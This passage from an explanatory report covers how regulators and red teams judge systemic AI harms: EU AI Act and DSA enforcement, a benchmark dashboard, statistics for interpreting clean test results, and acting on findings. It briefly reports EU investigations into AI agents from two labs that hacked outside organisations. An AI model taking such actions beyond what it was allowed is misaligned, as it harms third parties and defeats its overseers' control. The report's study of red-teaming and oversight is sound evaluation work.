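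The Code also covers models rather than finished products. A firm that builds a coding assistant on someone else's model generally has no duty under this chapter, even though it designs the approval screen and knows its customers. The model's developer should consider foreseeable uses, but may know little about how that firm's reviewers work.

### Enforcement of the AI Act in late 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request information, demand access to a model for testing, and require a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*,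 2026). The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions aren't enough.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek aren't on the list, and companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the Code to improve AI safety meaningfully if enough companies adopt it. Samwald and colleagues state, however, that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

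The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Answers about monitoring could eventually provide evidence of structural harm.

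In the cases that have drawn the most attention, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already supplied documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. These cases will help settle how far the Act reaches, but they won't show whether the AI Office will act on harm from benign outputs, because any competent reviewer would reject an agent's decision to hack a stranger's computers.

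The AI Office also has few people to look for such harm. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The think tank Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and others warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to develop the capacity to check them.

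### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA starts from what a service does to people, which makes it a more natural home for structural harm. Article 34 requires designated companies to assess risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, in four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination, media pluralism and the rights of the child
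- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Only the first group of risks depends on illegal content. The company must consider how its recommendation and advertising systems influence the risks, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. It must assess the risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

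An independent auditor checks the company's compliance every year, at the company's expense, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must publish its assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential material.

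Article 40 lets vetted researchers ask a national regulator to order a company to share internal data for the study of systemic risks, a right the Code doesn't give them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and protect the data. For the search summaries discussed earlier, they could request the share of searches with a summary and the number of clicks with and without one. They could then test the promise to website owners across the whole population instead of on about a thousand volunteers. Companies must also let eligible researchers use publicly accessible data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for failing to do so.

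### Two cases about TikTok's design

In April 2024, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The European Commission opened a case because it suspected TikTok had launched the rewards programme without first assessing the risk of addiction, especially among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently. That August, the Commission closed the case by making the promise binding.

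The Commission could act on the missing assessment without proving that any video was unlawful or that anyone had become addicted. Requiring assessments can therefore stop a structural harm early, although a company that files a poor assessment is harder to catch than one that files none.

In a larger case, the Commission issued preliminary findings in February 2026 that the infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations in TikTok's main app breached the DSA. It thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings. A company can examine the evidence, reply and offer changes before the Commission makes a final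 decision. That decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

If the Commission's findings are right, one of the world's largest platforms left some of the most informative measures out of its risk assessment. However, the Commission both investigates and decides the case, and one company's assessment is weak evidence of the quality of other companies' assessments.

The DSA has gaps too. Its narrow definition of an advertisement did not cover most of the promotions that the simulated teenagers saw in the TikTok audit described earlier. The law doesn't set a number of hours, notifications or night-time visits at which a design becomes unacceptable.

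### An open pipeline for systemic-risk evidence

Researchers have begun to build public evidence about the Code's mandatory risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (September 2026) assigned 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to the four risks and ran the items on 18 models.

They first test each item as published, but leave this result out of the final score because a model may have seen the item in training. They then vary the item by changing its wording, formality or framing, or by asking the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they place the request in an invented work setting, with instructions, documents and some pressure to comply. Where a benchmark has no fixed answer, two language models grade each response.

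The dashboard shows either the average over the varied versions or the worst result for each item. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average, 72.4 and 72.3 out of 100, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3. A company that reported only averages would hide that difference. Part of the drop from average to worst case is automatic, since the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average.

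Another control lowers the score of more capable models, which could do more damage if they misbehaved. If s is the safety score, c the capability score and w the weight on capability, the result is

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

Suppose one model has s = 80 and c = 60, and another has s = 60 and c = 20. With w = 0, the first model leads by 80 to 60. With w = 0.5, the scores are √(80 × 40) = 57 and √(60 × 80) = 69, so the second model leads. Emmerson and colleagues let users change w to see how the ranking depends on it, but an official setting a pass mark would have to choose a value.

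To check the grading, they compared the two AI judges with two people. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Raters who agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance have a kappa of 0.8. The two AI judges had kappas of 0.78 and 0.79 with people, close to the 0.82 between the two people. Agreement was lower on manipulation, the most social of the four risks, at 0.66 and 0.71, compared with 0.79 between the people. The check used fewer than a hundred responses, only five of them about loss of control, and one judge refused to grade 12 of the responses.

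Rewriting the items caused more trouble. A person compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and found that 80 (83%) still tested the same harm. For manipulation items, only 16 of 24 (67%) did. When the researchers changed only the wording or formality of manipulation items, half no longer tested the same harm.

Even with perfect grading, these scores wouldn't measure effects on society. The pipeline averages scores for separate items, so a model gets the same result whether it has a thousand users or a billion. It also doesn't record what people do after reading an answer. Most importantly, the items, though varied, begin from requests or situations designed to elicit bad behaviour, so the scores leave out harms that benign answers add up to.

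In Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, counting manipulative techniques was a poor guide to how much a model changed people's policy views. A dashboard that scored only the techniques could therefore mislead a regulator.

Emmerson and colleagues accept that their scores aren't a complete measure of systemic risk or of legal compliance. The index is useful for finding models that behave well only when a request has familiar wording. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it didn't represent. A company could easily exploit that confusion by presenting a good score as proof that its model is safe for society.

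### Whether the rules are too vague to fail anyone

A sceptic can point out that the Code relies on words like "appropriate", accepts "moderate" as an estimate of risk and lets a company choose many of its own criteria, so the company will rarely fail its own assessment. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that companies lack the independence and much of the expertise to manage such risks alone, and that they tend to fit new duties into existing routines. It also objects that companies reduce hazards one component at a time without checking whether people end up safer. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the US built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weak public services, as well as the broken levee, had contributed to the deaths.

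The essay proposes that organisations using AI assess particular uses instead of systemic risks. This would work well for adaptation, because a software firm can find out whether its own reviewers understand the code. It would fail for correlation, because no single employer can measure it. The vendor or a regulator would still have to examine the pattern across employers.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, raised a related concern in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the Code's first draft. It warned that effort spent on the draft's chosen categories could leave too little for risks with better recent evidence, or lead developers to treat those risks as properties of a model when they depend on context. The final Code still requires developers to assess the same four risks for every model, but leaves most societal risks to their judgement.

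Defenders of broad wording reply that a precise list would cover only harms people have already thought of. Samwald and colleagues want companies to interpret the Code by its purpose because AI changes quickly, and they require open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Bengio and colleagues call the same difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed to harm. Companies can also train their models to pass a fixed test.

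The TikTok cases support the defenders of vague rules on one point. Article 34 of the DSA doesn't mention infinite scroll or reward points, but its reference to well-being was broad enough to cover both. If legislators had listed the harmful features they knew about, companies could have avoided the rule by inventing new ones. A regulator can therefore find a company in breach of a vague rule, provided it has the staff and the will to argue the case. Reaching preliminary findings on TikTok's main app took two years.

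Rules can leave open which harms count and still be strict about how a company tests for them. The Code partly does this for the four mandatory risks, because a company must define measurable levels of risk in advance. For any other risk, a company may use "other appropriate" criteria if such levels are unsuitable, and the Code doesn't require those criteria to be measurable. This exception covers the societal risks, where companies most need to commit in advance. If the Code required a measure and a threshold for these risks too, companies could still identify new harms, and the AI Office would have something definite to check. For instance, a developer worried about dependence could choose its own withdrawal test, but would have to record the largest acceptable fall in unaided performance before seeing the result.

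## Judging the evidence and acting on it

Someone has to read the red team's report and decide what to do, whether the company chose to set a threshold or a law required it to. A report with no findings is the hardest to judge, because the product may be safe or the test may have been weak.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a hospital's managers think there is a 20% chance that an AI system has left their doctors unable to work safely without it. They commission a test that never raises a false alarm. If d is the chance that the test would reveal the harm, a clean result leaves a probability of

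0.2 × (1 − d) / [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8].

Suppose managers think there is a 20% chance that a harm exists, and a red team would detect it with probability d if it did. If the red team finds nothing and d is 5%, the chance that the harm exists falls only to 19%, so the managers have learned almost nothing. If d is 90%, it falls to 2.4%. Both reports would contain the same sentence, "we found no harm", and a reviewer can't interpret it without knowing d.

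Sometimes the team can calculate d, as with the Polish colonoscopy study, which had about a 75% chance of detecting a six-point fall in unaided performance. Otherwise the team has to measure d with a positive control, a case in which it knows the harm is present. A team that searches for harmful combinations of tools could plant one leak in each of 20 copies of the product. If the search finds 18, the estimate of d is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. If d were 68%, a clean result would leave a 7% chance of harm. Planted leaks may also be easier to find than real ones.

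False alarms matter too, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a test flags 90% of harmful products and 10% of safe ones, a clean result lowers the managers' estimate of the chance that a product is harmful from 20% to 2.7%. If the test flags 85% of safe products, a clean result lowers it only to 14%. A high detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that a test is good.

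The managers may disagree about the initial 20%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that reporting only a cautious upper limit on the risk, which would avoid this disagreement, can backfire when people use the figure in later decisions. It recommends using all the available information instead. A manager who starts at 50% would end at 9% after a clean result from the test with d = 90% and no false alarms. Readers can do this calculation for themselves if the report gives d and the false alarm rate.

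The acceptable probability of harm depends on how much worse it is to release a harmful product than to delay a safe one. If it is L times as bad, Kaur's rule permits release when the odds of harm are at most 1 to L. With L = 10, the limit is about 9%, so 2.4% is low enough and 19% is not. With L = 100, the limit is about 1%, and the hospital would need stronger evidence than either test provides.

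### Kaur's bound on benchmarks

Kaur also calculated how much a clean result on a fixed set of prompts can show. Suppose the true share of harmful replies is either p or half of p. If n independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np/2).

The number of clean prompts needed therefore grows as the harm becomes rarer.

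| Higher harm rate (p) | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of a harm rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur advises testers to rely on other kinds of evidence for such harms instead of building larger benchmarks.

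Kaur then checked the sizes of eight well-known test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items. A model that gives harmful replies 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without one, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. At a rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites contains. A model with that rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time. The audit uses only the suites' sizes and assumed harm rates, so it doesn't measure their quality. Two of the suites don't test for harmful replies, since XSTest's 250 prompts check whether a model refuses safe requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

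Kaur concludes that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful reply. This is easy to misread, because a tester would expect about five harmful replies at that rate, so finding only one also suggests that the product is safer than feared. However, one confirmed failure is enough to refute a guarantee that uses "every" or "never".

Even the last row of the table is too optimistic for structural harm, because it assumes that each prompt has some chance of revealing the problem. On road A no prompt had any chance of doing so, so someone who suspected jams with 20% probability should still put it at 20% after a million clean prompts.

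### Counting hospitals instead of prompts

Suppose the AI system has produced a million outputs in four hospitals, and all four coped when the software failed. Coping is something a hospital does as a whole, so this is a sample of four. If a share f of all hospitals would fail, four hospitals chosen at random would all cope with probability (1 − f)⁴. That probability doesn't drop to 5% until f reaches

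1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53%.

With no failures in four hospitals, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 53%. The shortcut 3/n would give 75%, but Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it only for samples larger than 30. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 hospitals without a failure, and getting below 5% takes 59.

Some harms affect individual patients but are more common in some hospitals than in others. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within one hospital are. With k hospitals and m outputs from each, the effective sample size is

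k × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

which can never exceed k/ρ, however large m becomes. If ρ is 0.05, a million outputs from four hospitals are worth about 80 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are worth four. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the usual range for training at clinical sites.

The same mistake can inflate the number of trials in expert testing. When an expert adapts each prompt to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial begins only when someone starts from scratch. Published reports rarely give enough detail to check this. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of failures and trials, and none with information about how closely the trials were related.

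### How instructions shape what testers find

A clean result also depends on what the testers were told to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and from a request to make the AI behave badly to a detailed list of risks.

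To measure how instructions affect red teaming results, researchers rewrote the instructions from five real exercises, each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed each of the 45 versions against five models, producing 20,812 usable results. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%), but less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Changing the kind of harm in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under test (1.31).

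The results for examples and definitions are weaker than they look because each original set of instructions either had them or didn't, so the comparisons rest on five sets, not 20,812 attacks. The testers were also simulated, and people might respond differently. A red team shouldn't drop its definition of harm to find more failures, because it would then have no way to decide what counts as a failure.

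Feffer and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that an exercise can't rule out harms its instructions left out. If a company asks testers to "find harmful replies" from a coding assistant and they find none, that is no evidence that reviewers understand the assistant's code. Anyone judging the results therefore needs to see the instructions, or at least a full description of them.

### Harm that comes from somewhere else

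A red team can make the opposite error by blaming a product for a change in the wider world. If nobody can explain the code, the guarantee that someone understands it is broken whatever the cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If reviewers stopped reading the code because the firm had laid off half of them, removing the assistant won't help much.

For the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, in *The environment and disease* (1965), the decisive question was whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the harm occurs. His nine considerations for judging this became famous as a checklist, though *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* says he never intended them as one. For an AI product, the most useful evidence is usually a comparison group, the timing of the change, whether more exposure brings more harm, and a mechanism that makes testable predictions.

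After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. Even if every answer from ChatGPT was correct, the public archive was growing more slowly. However, weekly posts had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% on average and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. If the 25% figure is right, Stack Overflow would have had about 53,000 posts a week without ChatGPT, so ChatGPT would account for roughly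 two-thirds of the drop. The true share could be higher, since some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions.

The gap widened in the months after the release, and posts about the most widely used programming languages tended to fall furthest. This fits the idea that people stopped posting questions ChatGPT could answer well. If so, easy questions on common topics should disappear first, and Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that they did in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. Basic questions about Python fell from 33% of the total before the release to 7% three years later, mostly in topics that already had many posts. The mix of topics had not shifted like this between 2019 and 2022. Advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%, but the total was shrinking, so people weren't necessarily asking more of them.

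By contrast, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* by Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) reports that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The study uses US records of unemployment claims. A simple before-and-after model shows a large effect after the launch, but the effect was no longer significant when the analysis allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to rising interest rates. The records end in October 2025 and miss many new graduates, who often can't claim benefits, so the study doesn't rule out harm to beginners or later job losses. Frank is affiliated with Microsoft, which has an interest in the answer.

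### Acting before the cause is certain

Sometimes nobody can run the experiment that would establish what caused a harm. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* notes that randomly assigning nursing homes to commercial owners would be neither ethical nor feasible, so policymakers must rely on observational studies. Rosner (2015) quotes Hill's warning that incomplete science gives no one the freedom "to postpone the action that it appears to demand".

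Hill thought the evidence required should depend on the action. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up smoking. By the same reasoning, a software firm could cap the assistant's changes for a month on a reasonable suspicion, because the cap disrupts little work and is easy to reverse. The firm should have a comparison group before it abandons the assistant or dismisses the reviewers. If a guarantee is already broken, the firm should stop making it immediately, whatever the cause.

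### Why organisations ignore findings

Good evidence doesn't ensure that anyone will act. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven reported that testing began only after developers had built the software, when changes were expensive. One team testing a weather-prediction system gained access to its internal controls and paused its sensors. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defending engineers couldn't fix it. The managers, who wanted the defenders to win, were furious and ordered the team to stop.

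Other companies did only enough to avoid a regulator's attention. An engineer at an online shop said the firm would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety. Red teams also tended to have little authority. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Some companies did more. One that was developing an AI therapist arranged for human counsellors to help distressed test users.

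More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and the sample is too small to show how common these problems are. Still, they seem especially likely to affect structural findings. An engineer can often block a bad reply without consulting anyone, but acting on a finding that reviewers have too little time would mean changing the schedule and the budget. Before testing, the team should therefore agree on who will receive its findings and who must respond.

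### Choosing a remedy and testing it

A company can respond to a structural finding by changing the model, the interface, the volume of work, the staffing or the promise itself. For the coding assistant, the choices might look like this:

| Change | Example | Who can decide | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Train it to write shorter, simpler changes | The model's developer | Whether reviewers can explain the new changes |
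| Interface | Make approvers explain a change before they can approve it | The assistant's maker | Whether they can still explain it without AI help |
| Volume | Cap changes at 300 a day | The customer's engineering managers | Whether urgent fixes now wait too long |
| Staffing | Employ 27 reviewers instead of 20 | The customer's senior management | Whether the new reviewers understand the code |
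| Promise | Promise that a person understands 95% of changes | The executives of the assistant's maker | Whether the product meets the new figure |

For each change it recommends, the report should name someone with the power to make it. "Reviewers should take more care" is a poor recommendation because reviewers don't control how many changes they review or how much time they have. If the assistant's maker rents its model from another company, it can't retrain the model, but it can set a default cap. Lowering the promise, even openly, doesn't reduce the danger that a firm will be unable to repair its own software.

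Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix hasn't caused new ones. The retest should repeat the failed test with the same threshold and a fresh sample. Teams may face pressure to skip the retest. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues recalled a manager who wanted only new attacks, assuming that engineers had already fixed the documented ones.

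A retest may also need a larger sample than the original test. Seventeen audits were enough to expose a firm where a quarter of changes had no real review. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of changes are unexplained, the firm needs 59 audits without a failure. If it has 20 reviewers and audits of the same reviewer are correlated at ρ = 0.2, it needs about 115. The team should repeat the audits after any major update, and also a few months after the retest because people may return to old habits.

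### A checklist for rejecting a report

A reviewer should send a report back if the answer to any of these questions is no:

1. Did the team record the guarantee and the threshold before testing began?
2. Does the report include the testers' instructions and list the harms they didn't look for?
3. Did the test reproduce the conditions in which the harm would appear, such as a realistic number of users, workload and length of use?
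4. Does the report define one independent trial and give exact numbers of trials and failures?
5. Does it give an upper bound on the failure rate that allows for related trials?
6. Did the team measure or calculate how often the test would detect the harm, and how often it would raise a false alarm?
7. If the report blames the product for a change, does it compare similar people or places without the product, or explain why nobody could make that comparison?
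8. Does every finding have a named person with the power to fix it, a deadline and a date for the retest?
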